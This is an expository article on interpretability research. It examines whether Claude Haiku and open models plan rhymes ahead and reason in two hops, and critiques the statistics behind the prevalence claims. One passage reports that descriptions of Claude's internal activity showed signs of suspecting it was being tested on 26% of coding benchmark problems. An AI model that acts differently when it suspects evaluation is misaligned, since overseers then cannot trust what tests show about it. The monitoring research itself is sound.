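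Even on the prompt chosen to illustrate planning, only 56% of the lines end in "rabbit" or "habit." Judging by the percentages, the newline features seem to shift the odds among possible endings without committing Haiku to one word. Lindsey and colleagues stress that the model holds several candidates at once.

### Writing towards the ending

A plan for the last word should also affect the words before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* separates two requirements, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the word. The paper illustrates the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", and that representation may be why it later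 writes "Austin". But it could predict the "is" in between without knowing the capital, so this would be forward planning only.

Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like", to look for backward planning in the couplet. The "rabbit" features on the newline promoted a group of features for comparisons that end in a noun, and these promoted "like". The researchers let Haiku write as far as "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit" at the newline. Haiku dropped both the comparison and the rabbit, finishing the line with "a powerful habit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* singles out this experiment as causal evidence, whereas most earlier work had shown only that a model's internal activity contains information about later words.

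The lines that Haiku wrote from scratch mostly support the same conclusion. With "green" injected, Haiku wrote "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green", which leads naturally to its last word. However, the injection also put green in places where a planned ending wouldn't need it. The paper prints four lines from this experiment that ended in "sheen" or "red", and all four mention green earlier, including "debating whether it was green or red". Some of the change in the middle of the line may therefore come from a shift of topic towards green things rather than from preparation for an ending.

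*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses a stricter test that could separate the two. The test removes the last word from a model's original line and from the line it wrote under steering, then has the model complete each while steered towards the new rhyme. If the model wrote the steered line to fit the new rhyme, that line should lead to the new rhyme more often than the original does. For Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues report example lines and the probabilities of the endings, but no comparison of this kind.

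### One poem, 70% and "about half"

The paper traces only one poem in the case study step by step, the "rabbit" couplet. Readers could easily mistake either of the two other figures that accompany it for a measure of how often Haiku plans.

Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems and injected the "rabbit" and "green" features. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If each poem had one trial per word, as the printed examples suggest, that is 35 successes in 50. The Clopper–Pearson interval would then be about 55% to 82%, or somewhat wider if we account for each poem supplying two trials.

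This rate comes from a random sample. But because researchers put the feature in themselves, it measures how often Haiku follows a planted plan, not how often it forms one on its own.

The planted plans in the examples are very different from those Haiku would form for itself. None of the eight successes printed in the paper rhymes with its first line. For instance, after "There once was a bot named Claude," Haiku wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where its unaltered line had ended in "flawed". A plan to make the lines rhyme would be unlikely to produce that ending. One of the eight, "Soft and slow like a timid hare", doesn't end in the injected word, so either the scoring accepted near-synonyms or the example is a mistake. The experiment also chose the poems at random but not the planted words, so the 70% is strictly a rate for "rabbit" and "green", and Clark's objection applies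 to any claim about planted words in general.

The second figure is in a footnote, where the team reports finding "planned word features in about half of the poems we investigated". This is the closest the paper comes to a prevalence figure, and it is unrelated to the replacement model's 50% match with the original model on next tokens. The footnote doesn't give the number of poems or explain how the team chose them. Five poems out of ten would give an interval from 19% to 81%, and 20 out of 40 would give one from 34% to 66%. Both intervals would be valid only if the poems were a random sample.

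### What "about half" could mean

According to the footnote, the CLT may have had no features for the words Haiku was planning in the other half, or Haiku may not always plan.

The first is plausible because, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, their CLTs aren't large enough to have a feature for every concept a model might represent. If Haiku planned to end a line on "marzipan" and the CLT had no feature for marzipan, the plan would be hidden in an error node. The second is plausible because improvisation is often good enough, particularly for an easy rhyme. The authors don't choose between them.

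A little arithmetic shows how far apart the two readings are. If the method never reports a plan that isn't there, then

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{detection rate}.$$

With an observed rate of 50%, a perfect detection rate means that Haiku planned in 50% of the poems. A detection rate of 80% means that it planned in about 63% of them, and a detection rate of 60% means about 83%. A detection rate of 50% means that Haiku planned in every poem. The detection rate can't be any lower, since prevalence can't exceed 100%. The footnote is therefore compatible with any prevalence from 50% to 100% among the poems the team examined.

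Allowing for false positives widens the range. A false positive here would be a poem in which a feature for a possible last word is active on the newline but makes no difference to the ending. Writing $p$ for prevalence, $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the share of unplanned poems that look planned,

$$0.5 = p\,d + (1-p)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{0.5-f}{d-f}.$$

If $f$ is 20%, the prevalence is about 38% with perfect detection and 75% with a detection rate of 60%. The footnote mentions finding features in these poems but doesn't mention intervening on each poem to see whether the features mattered, so there is no good reason to assume that $f$ is zero.

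Both readings also assume that Haiku either plans a word or doesn't. The "it" endings suggest something in between, in which the model carries a rhyming sound forward from the first line and chooses the word late. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that two Gemma models were easier to steer towards a family of rhymes than towards a particular word. Carrying a sound forward doesn't count as planning if planning means fixing a later word in advance. A looser definition that included it would give a higher rate of planning from the same poems.

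### How to tell the readings apart

One easy test would use the CLTs that Ameisen and colleagues already trained for Haiku, which range from 300,000 to 30 million features. Someone could run several of them on the same poems and count how many poems show planned-word features at each size. If the share were still rising at 30 million features, the largest CLT would probably be missing plans too. If it levelled off near a half, this would favour the view that Haiku sometimes doesn't plan. The result would be suggestive at best, because larger CLTs also split concepts into narrower features, which are harder to recognise as the same plan.

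A better test would avoid the CLT. Lindsey and colleagues mention the possibility of collecting poems written by the model and training classifiers to predict the last word of the coming line. Researchers could apply such a classifier to the model's activity at the newline in the poems where the CLT found nothing. If it predicted those line endings as well as it did for the other half of the poems, that would mean the information was there and the CLT had missed it.

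But information can be present without the model using it. Ma and Rui (2026) therefore combined two methods in *Where's the Plan?*, a study of open models. They first trained simple classifiers on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word, and compared how well these did at the newline and at later tokens. They then used activation patching, which meant running a model on a first line with a different rhyme, copying its internal state at the newline into the original run, and checking whether the second line switched to the new rhyme. In most of the larger models, the newline contained information about the rhyme but patching it had almost no effect, so classifiers alone would have suggested that these models were planning when patching did not support that.

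Patching could supply the detection rate missing from the formula. Anthropic would have to run the experiment, because it has not released Haiku's weights. It would patch a random sample of couplets and record which endings changed. Among the couplets whose endings changed, the share in which the CLT also showed planned-word features would estimate the detection rate. The share of all sampled couplets whose endings changed would estimate prevalence directly, at least for plans held at the newline.

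The choice of patch also matters. A state copied from a line with a different rhyme carries a new sound and perhaps a new word, so patching it in can't show whether the model planned the word or only the sound. *What's the plan?* steered models between "night" and "light", which rhyme with each other, so any change in how often each word appeared had to reflect the word itself rather than its rhyme. For Haiku, the equivalent would be to patch between two first lines that call for the same rhyme but usually lead to different last words.

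### Which claims about Haiku stand

On the "grab it" prompt, features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active before the second line begins, and changing them changes both the line's ending and some of the words leading up to it. These results come from the original model and establish that Haiku has planned forward at least once. The evidence that it also planned backward is good but more limited, since it comes mainly from one intermediate word and a selection of rewritten lines. The 25 sampled poems support a broader claim about capability, that Haiku will usually end a line on "green" or "rabbit" if someone first activates the features for that word.

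None of this shows how often Haiku plans without intervention. The paper says that the model "often activates" features for candidate endings before writing a line, which is fair if "often" means in about half of an unspecified set of poems. A reader who takes it to mean "normally" is assuming a detection rate that nobody has measured. The paper also doesn't show Haiku improvising any of its other rhymes, so concluding that it does would be equally unsafe.

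## Tests of the couplet result in other models and tasks

Outside researchers can't rerun the "rabbit" experiments on Haiku, so they have looked for the same behaviour in open models. Five studies between August 2025 and September 2026 reached conclusions ranging from planning in every model tested to no sign of it. They disagree partly because they tested different models and partly because they used different definitions of "planning".

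### Two conditions for a plan

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, from August 2025, gives a definition precise enough for a largely automatic procedure to apply. It uses features from sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express the activity at one point in a model as a small number of active features. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it meets two conditions:

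- **Future-token encoding.** The later token is among the handful that the feature promotes most strongly.
- **Precursor influence.** If researchers subtract the feature at an early position and let the model write on from there, the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the planned one changes, and the planned token disappears from the output.

If a feature encodes the later token but affects it only at the last moment, the model is improvising. A "can't say" label covers tokens that already appear in the prompt, which the model might be copying, and cases where subtracting the feature turns the output into nonsense.

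The second condition excludes some of what other researchers call planning. A model that selects "Austin" early has planned forward, but it doesn't meet the condition if it would have written the same words leading up to "Austin" anyway.

On the carrot couplet, no feature in Gemma-2-2B met both conditions. The researchers then examined the circuit behind "habit" by hand. One group of features responded to sounds and another to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must", while the features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the final step. This is only one prompt, so it provides little evidence about how often Gemma-2-2B improvises.

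The coding experiment is broader. It used Mostly Basic Programming Problems (MBPP), a collection of short Python exercises. The researchers took the first 60 problems solved by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which was trained further to follow requests. They labelled 13 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label.

In one of the 13 cases, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which it does with an expression ending in "x[1]". Several tokens before the "1", while the model is predicting a comma, a feature already promotes the "1". When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the resulting code failed its test.

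The rate of planning in this sample depends on how one counts the 36 unlabelled problems. If the model planned in none of them, the rate is 13 out of 60, or 22%. If it planned in all of them, the rate is 82%. Leaving them out gives 13 out of 24, or 54%. The researchers left ambiguous cases out of their totals, which is reasonable for comparing clear examples, but the model may plan more or less often in those cases than in the rest.

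The labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Some features met both conditions even though only one of their ten most promoted tokens appeared later and the others were unrelated to the task. Some of these matches could be coincidence, since short tokens such as "1" and "2" are common in code. Labeling whole problems also hides a good deal of variation, because the model sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. The rate would be different if it were counted by token instead of by problem.

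The researchers also ran the base model, the version before instruction tuning, on the 24 labelled problems. It solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning problems. The tuned model solved all 24 because the researchers had kept only problems it could solve. In one failure, the base model had a feature for the correct next step in a formula and another for a misplaced minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign feature produced the right formula. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice among plans that the base model can already form.

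### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

In January 2026, *What's the plan?* extended the search to 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It required both forward and backward planning, and tested for each on couplets with a simpler method than tracing features.

The researchers collected 1,050 first lines in ten rhyme families, such as lines ending in "-ing" or "-ight". To steer a model from one family to another, they averaged its activity at one token over many lines from each family and took the difference:

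$$\mathbf{s} = 1.5\,\left(\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{new}} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}\right)$$

They added this vector at a single token near the end of the first line and let the model write the second. They took a second line that rhymed with the new family as evidence of forward planning. In most models, this happened about as often as unsteered lines had rhymed with the old family.

To test for backward planning, the researchers took a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", removed its last word, and gave it back to the model without the first line. If the model completes the line with an "-ick" word more often than chance, even though there is no longer a first line to rhyme with, then the remaining words make that ending more likely. All 23 models passed this test, and the researchers concluded that planning is universal from 1 billion parameters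 up.

The forward half of that conclusion is less well supported than it appears. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Changing a model's representation of the last word is much like changing the word itself. A model that did not compute the rhyme until the end of the second line, and only then used information from the last word of the first, would respond in the same way.

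The backward half is harder to explain without a plan, since improvisation gives no reason to expect lines that lead to the rhyme. Subject matter could account for some of it, though. A first line ending in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and so is the next line, which might be enough to suggest "night" without a plan. Steered lines also led to their new rhymes, but this doesn't fully rule out subject matter, because a vector averaged over lines ending in "night" and "light" may encode their subject as well as their sound.

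The researchers found backward planning in a second task that doesn't involve rhyme. They asked questions whose answers were nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", and steered each model from one noun towards the other. In all 23 models, steering towards a noun that begins with a consonant also changed the article before it from "an" to "a".

In the "night" and "light" experiment, steering changed the probability of a given ending by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word, as Haiku did, may emerge only in larger models.

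### Fetching the rhyme late

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (April 2026) reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. It traced couplets in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time.

To test forward planning, the researchers weakened the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The 8-billion and 14-billion models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. If matching vowels count as a rhyme, as in "craze" and "page", the figure rises to as much as 60%.

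Steering changed the words in the middle of the line, but in the stricter backward test, the steered line and the original led to the new rhyme about equally often. In the two largest models, the steered line led to it slightly more often, as would be expected if the models were planning the rhyme.

The attribution graphs suggest how a model can rhyme without such preparation. The rhyme has little effect on most of the second line. Features that detect the approaching end of that line then make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound it needs. When the researchers boosted those features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens ahead of time.

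*What's the plan?* found backward planning in Qwen models and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* found almost none, but their tests differ. In the first, an ordinary line has to lead to its own rhyme more often than chance. In the second, a steered line has to lead to the new rhyme better than a line written for a different rhyme, while the steering is still on. A line that makes its rhyme only slightly more likely would pass the first test and could easily fail the second, particularly if the steering hides the effect of the line's words. The rule for finding rhyme features also missed some of them, which would weaken the steering. On this evidence, the Qwen models may prepare a little for their rhymes, but they don't build the line around them.

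The models do plan over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually chose correctly, while the smallest two always wrote "a". When a model had chosen wrongly, boosting the features for the planned noun to five times their normal activity made "an" much more likely.

The same intervention did almost nothing when the correct article was "a", although the models had about as many planning features active in those cases. "A" is the usual choice in English, and a model needs the plan only when it has to depart from that default. A prevalence claim about planning therefore depends on which nouns the prompts contain. If most were nouns like "teacher", a researcher would often find planning features but rarely find that they affected the choice of article, whereas with nouns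 like "accountant" they would affect it much of the time.

### Whether the plan sits at the newline

The Haiku study located the plan at the newline token. In May 2026, Ma and Rui published probing and patching experiments that show how much the role of that token differs between models.

The probes were tested on 200 couplets held back from a set of 1,200. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the newline had a clear advantage over the first token of the second line only in the largest models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters. In their models of up to 8 billion parameters, the difference could have been zero. Gemma-3 models showed an advantage at every size, growing from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

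The rhyming word came eight tokens after the newline on average. On ordinary prose, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The information at the newline therefore has something to do with couplets, and isn't just information that a model carries about upcoming words in any text.

Patching the newline had a strong effect in only one of 14 models. Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme in 67% of lines when Ma and Rui replaced the newline's state at every layer. No other model exceeded 7%. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked in most models, producing the new rhyme in 76% of lines for Qwen3-32B and 75% for Llama-3.1-70B. Those models apparently take the rhyme from the word itself.

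In Gemma-3-27B, control over the rhyme passes from the last word to the newline at about layer 30. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). *What's the plan?* had also found this model unusually easy to steer at the newline. Gemma-3-27B, like Haiku, therefore keeps a rhyme at the newline.

The 67% comes from 100 lines but only five pairs of prompts. When Ma and Rui replaced the state at the single most effective layer, the rate varied from 40% on one pair to 90% on another, so more lines from the same pairs wouldn't add much information. The prompts also supplied the opening words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". The experiment tests whether the newline controls the rhyme, but not whether the model shapes the line to suit that rhyme.

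### Three claims, and one that held

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separated the position experiment on Haiku into three claims: the intervention works at only one position, that position is the newline, and features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. The first claim could be true even if the model does not plan, because injecting a word just before it is due would also work at only one position.

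The study covers four models with between 0.6 billion and 2.6 billion parameters, in seven combinations of model, open CLT and rhyme. The first claim held in all seven, but the position of greatest effect was the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word was due, in six combinations and one token earlier in the other. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also had their greatest effect at the end of the prompt, though a far smaller one, so the position alone is poor evidence that the model decides there.

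Those prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing left to plan. For a fairer test, Jacopin cut the prompts back to the newline, steered there, and let the models write the whole line. In one Gemma setup, the injected word "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but steering hardly affected the ending. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still ends in the poem's original rhyme.

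The direction of this result depends on how one counts successes. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 of 720 without steering to 38 with it, but some lines that open with "around" also repeat it at the end. If one excludes lines where "around" appears before the last word, the count falls from 20 without steering to 4 with it. Jacopin chose this recount after seeing the data and labels it exploratory. The same recount would be useful for Haiku, because the 70% success rate for planted words also counts lines that end in the injected word.

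### Eleven lines in 1,260

All of these experiments depended on finding the right features, so they could have missed a plan that the CLTs don't represent. Jacopin's final test doesn't use a CLT. It uses pairs of unfinished poems that are identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth. Jacopin ran Gemma 2 2B on one poem, copied the model's entire state at the newline, at every layer, into a run on the other poem, and let the model write the fourth line. Because the poems are otherwise identical, the copied state can differ from the one it replaces only in information about that last word and its rhyme.

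The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 lines that had that rhyme without the copying. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a switching rate of about 1.4%.

The copied state differed measurably between the two poems, and copying it changed the text. With copying, 33 lines opened with the other poem's third-line word, compared with 4 without it. So the state at the newline contained information about how the third line had ended, but that information had little effect on the rhyme.

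Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, not a refutation. On this reading, Haiku plans its rhymes at the newline, but below some size a model chooses the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. The boundary would lie between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Haiku, which Jacopin takes to be a hundred to a thousand times larger than the models in the study. An earlier version of the paper said that the small models improvise. Reviewers objected that failing to find a plan doesn't prove that there isn't one, and Jacopin now says that the second and third claims were "not recovered".

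The patching test makes a hidden plan at the newline much less likely in Gemma 2 2B. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on these poems to test. The test can't confirm that model size explains this result, because the study included no larger model that does plan.

### How the definition moves the rate

The five studies did not count the same thing, or count it over the same population.

| Study | What counts as planning | What the study counted | Result |
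|---|---|---|---|
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | An early feature encodes a later token, and removing it changes the next token, the path and the later token | Coding problems in one model | 13 planning, 11 improvising, 36 without either label |
| *What's the plan?* | Steering near the end of line one changes the rhyme, and lines lead to their rhymes | Models | 23 of 23 |
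| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Steering changes the rhyme, and the new words suit it better than the old ones did | Couplets in five models | Forward planning in about 40% of cases in the larger models, little sign of backward planning |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing the newline's state changes the rhyme | Models | 1 of 14 |
| Jacopin | The newline holds features for the rhyme and controls it | Combinations of model, CLT and rhyme | 0 of 7 |

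Three of these studies tested Qwen3-14B and reached different conclusions. *What's the plan?* reports that the model plans, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that it plans forward but not backward. Ma and Rui found no working plan at the newline, since they could change the model's rhyme in 63% of lines through the last word but in only 7% through the newline. These findings are compatible because each study sets a different threshold for what counts as planning, and the model takes its rhyme from the end of the first line and prepares for it slightly or not at all.

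The results across models are also weak evidence of how often any one model plans. "23 of 23" is a prevalence claim about models, and it would still be true if each model planned only one couplet in ten. The closest figure to a rate for couplets is the 67% for Gemma-3-27B, because the replacement states in that experiment came from the model's own runs on real lines. But the experiment used five hand-picked pairs of prompts rather than a random sample of couplets, and the figure measures control of a rhyme sound, which is less than a plan for a word.

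### What a null result in a small model leaves standing

The existence claim about Haiku concerns one model and at least one prompt. Gemma-2-2B is a different model, so its failure to plan the same couplet doesn't contradict that claim, but it does contradict the broader claim that language models in general plan their rhymes. The results for the Qwen and Llama models also contradict the broader claim if planning means using the newline.

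To undermine the claim about Haiku, one would have to show that Lindsey and colleagues misread their experiment, for example by finding the same pattern in models that don't plan. The small models provide a rough check, which favours the original reading. Injecting a word into them changed the rhyme only when it was done just before the rhyme was due, as one would expect if the injection simply made the model output that word. In Haiku, injecting "green" changed the ending only when it was done at the newline, several words earlier. The comparison is imperfect because Jacopin chose features by the words they promote, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing back from Haiku's output.

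Haiku's behaviour also can't be estimated by extending a trend from the small models. Signs of planning generally grow with size within a family, and *What's the plan?* also found them stronger after instruction tuning, but size alone isn't enough. Llama-3.1-70B barely responds at the newline, while Gemma-3-27B, with well under half as many parameters, responds strongly. The even smaller Gemma2 9B can be steered there too. In Jacopin's tests, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model showed larger relative effects than its 1.7-billion-parameter sibling, though the effects in both models were too weak to change the text.

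Nobody has established why the Gemma models differ. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* offers a more general reason why planning might emerge late. For most of its training, a model predicts each token of existing text. If it fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" instead of "an", the text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" correctly. It is penalized only for the wrong article. A model trained on its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

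### A couplet in a newer Claude model

The open models in these studies are much less capable than the leading commercial ones, for which the evidence is again a single couplet. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) announced a method for turning a model's internal activity into readable text. One copy of the model describes the activity in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the method in full.

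In the announcement's example, descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activity indicate that it plans to end a couplet with "rabbit" before it reaches that word. The announcement doesn't give a rate of planning, and a description of the activity is weaker evidence than an intervention. The descriptions can also be wrong, sometimes mentioning details that were never in the text. Anthropic recommends looking for recurring themes and checking them with other methods.

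Anthropic has nevertheless used the tool to count signs that Claude suspects it is being tested. The descriptions contained such signs on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding tasks, and in less than 1% of real conversations with users who had agreed to share their data. Researchers could count planned rhymes in the same way by drawing couplets at random and recording how often the description at the newline names the word that later ends the line. To estimate prevalence from that count, they would still have to measure how often the descriptions omit a real plan or include a false one.

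## The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduce their method with a two-step question. They gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. The right answer alone doesn't show whether Haiku did the same or skipped the state because Dallas and Austin appeared together so often in its training data.

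Researchers call each step a hop and the unmentioned item in the middle, here Texas, the bridge entity. Two-hop reasoning is latent if the model does it without writing out the first step.

### Two routes to Austin

In the attribution graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas". Separately, features for "capital" activated a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly promoted "say Austin", completing the two-step route. According to a later passage on patterns common to many graphs, "Dallas" features also had direct positive connections to "Austin" features. This shortcut was active at the same time as the two-step route and pushed towards the same answer.

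The inhibition tests mostly matched the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital. Haiku evidently handles the place and the type of answer separately. But suppressing "Dallas" can't distinguish the two-step route from the shortcut, because both start from "Dallas".

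The swap experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers made a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so any direct path from Dallas to Austin was presumably still active, and the California features overrode it. Swaps with other places also worked, though the features for some places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

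"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" concludes that "in this example, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally", alongside shortcut reasoning. That is an existence claim, and the swap of Texas features for California features supports it well. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer, because the researchers chose how strongly to activate the California features.

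### What supports "routinely"

The introduction's claim that Haiku "routinely" reasons in several steps goes further, and the case for it has to come from the other examples.

Several other prompts also involve an intermediate step that the prompt doesn't state. In one, a pregnant patient has high blood pressure and pain in her upper right abdomen, and Haiku has to choose one more symptom to ask about. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it are active and lead to the answer "visual disturbances". When the researchers suppressed these features, Haiku instead asked about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. In another, Haiku is asked to advertise a mixture of bleach and ammonia and has to connect the two with a toxic gas before it refuses. Given "(4 + 5) * 3", it represents the 9 on the way to 27.

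These cases show that Haiku also takes intermediate steps outside geography. They are reasonable evidence that it does so "routinely" if the word means in varied settings without special prompting. They are very weak evidence if it means on most prompts that call for such steps, because the authors picked the cases from the minority of graphs they could make sense of. One of the medical examples is also doubtful, since Haiku suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain and the authors couldn't tell from the graph whether it was weighing the two likely diagnoses.

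The paper is also more cautious in its review of earlier work than in its introduction. It notes that other researchers found two-hop recall to be "not always present" and calls this consistent with the Haiku results.

### The same question for fifty states

Birardi and Paulo (2026) have since tried the Dallas question on a population of entities. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, which also proposed a way to automate the grouping of features, used Gemma-2-2B with a public CLT of about 2.5 million features. The study covered 97 entities from four domains: US cities, characters in books, commercial products and paintings. For each entity, they wrote five differently worded prompts with the same answer and drew a graph for each prompt. They then compared entities within each domain, which made 1,592 pairs, 1,225 of them pairs of US cities.

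Birardi and Paulo measured Jaccard overlap, the number of features that two entities' graphs share divided by the number that appear in either. The US pairs averaged 0.465, and the other domains averaged between 0.286 and 0.364. These figures measure how closely the features for one entity match those for another, since the 1,225 pairs are all the ways to choose two cities from fifty. They do not measure stability across phrasings, although Birardi and Paulo present them as a test of it.

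The pair of Dallas and Oakland had motivated the early analyses. When Birardi and Paulo analyzed the whole population, they found that this pair ranked at about the 93rd percentile among US pairs, and that population means were 10 to 15 percentage points lower than the figures they had first reported for the pair.

This warning appears under a table of a different measure, the share of common features that play the same role in both graphs. The pair's counts suggest that the warning mainly concerns the Jaccard overlap. The Dallas and Oakland graphs have 148 features in common out of 265, an overlap of 0.56, which is nine points above the US mean. Of those 148 features, 119 (80%) keep the same role, which is only about four points above the mean of 77%. On a third measure, the share of a graph's total influence that comes from features with an unchanged role, the pair is slightly below average,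 at about 50% against 53%.

A pair chosen because its graphs look clear will tend to overstate the average on any measure that goes with clarity. Suppose that clarity and overlap are both normally distributed across pairs, with a correlation of $r$. A pair whose clarity is $z$ standard deviations above the mean then has an expected overlap of

$$r\,z$$

standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, a pair two standard deviations clearer than average would be expected to sit one standard deviation up on overlap, at the 84th percentile. Some positive correlation is likely here, since two graphs look neatly parallel partly because they share features. Birardi and Paulo could see how unusual their pair was only after measuring the other 1,224.

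Even the corrected average doesn't measure how often Gemma reasons in two steps, because the graphs for two cities would share features for "capital", "state" and "is" even if Gemma went straight from each city to the answer. The overlap was highest in the early layers (0.54) and fell to 0.29 in the late ones, where features are more specific to each entity.

### Planting a different state

A second experiment by Birardi and Paulo addresses the question more directly. They repeated the Texas-for-California swap on Gemma for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states, suppressing features from one state's graph and boosting those from another's. They swapped the city, state and capital features, alone and in combination. The table gives the results at one fixed strength.

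| Features swapped | Pairs in which Gemma switched to the new capital |
|---|---|
| City only | 8% |
| State only | 24% |
| Capital only | 20% |
| State and capital | 44% |
| City, state and capital | 31% |

When the researchers picked the best combination and strength for each pair, the success rate rose to 72.8%. Random feature sets of the same size succeeded less than 5% of the time, so the labels correspond to something real.

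But the closest equivalent to the Haiku swap is the state-only row, at 24%. The 72.8% figure is not a fair comparison because many of the successful combinations include features for the new capital itself, and boosting features for "Sacramento" could produce "Sacramento" whether or not the model looks up the capital from the state. The 24% would probably have been higher if the researchers had tuned the strength for each pair, since many swaps that failed at the default strength worked at a lower one.

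The failures don't show that Gemma skips the state, either. Some states, such as Nevada and Vermont, rarely worked as targets, and Birardi and Paulo note that Gemma gives those states' capitals a low probability even without any intervention. As with the planted rhymes, even a successful swap doesn't show how often the model supplies the state on its own.

Here too, Dallas was an easier case than most. With Texas as the target and the same freedom to choose the best settings, the swap to Austin worked from 40 of the 49 other states (82%).

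### Counting both hops

Researchers had tried to measure how often language models perform latent two-hop recall a year before the Haiku study. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three LLaMA-2 models, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

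The first-hop test used the model's internal state to estimate how strongly it was recalling "Stevie" at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'". In about 70% of cases, this recall was stronger than when the prompt named a different song, "Thriller", where chance would give 50%. The second-hop test nudged the internal state towards stronger recall of Stevie Wonder. In about 60% of cases, this moved the model's answer closer to the one it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", where chance would again give 50%. Both tests succeeded on about 40% of prompts, where chance would give 25%.

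So 40% is not the share of prompts on which the models reasoned in two steps. If every prompt that used the route passed both tests, and a quarter of the others passed by luck, the true share $p$ would satisfy

$$0.40 = p + 0.25\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.20.$$

The real share could well be higher, because Yang and colleagues looked for the effect at one layer and one position at a time. They describe their results as a possible lower bound.

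The average also hides large differences between types of question. In the 70-billion-parameter model, up to 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts, the joint rate expected if each hop worked 80% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "more than 80% of the prompts", which overstates the joint rate. Questions about the national anthem of a president's country did well in every model, while some other types showed almost no sign of the route. A rate for "two-hop questions" therefore depends heavily on the mix of types. Larger models were better at the first hop but no better at the second.

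### The newest rates

More recent studies mostly count correct answers given without any written reasoning. A correct answer is easier to score than an internal state, but it can come from a shortcut. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts, so that a correct answer to a two-hop question would be definite evidence of composition. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented one with a real one. Their success with the mixed pairs supports an existence claim with the shortcut ruled out by design, which isn't possible with the Dallas prompt.

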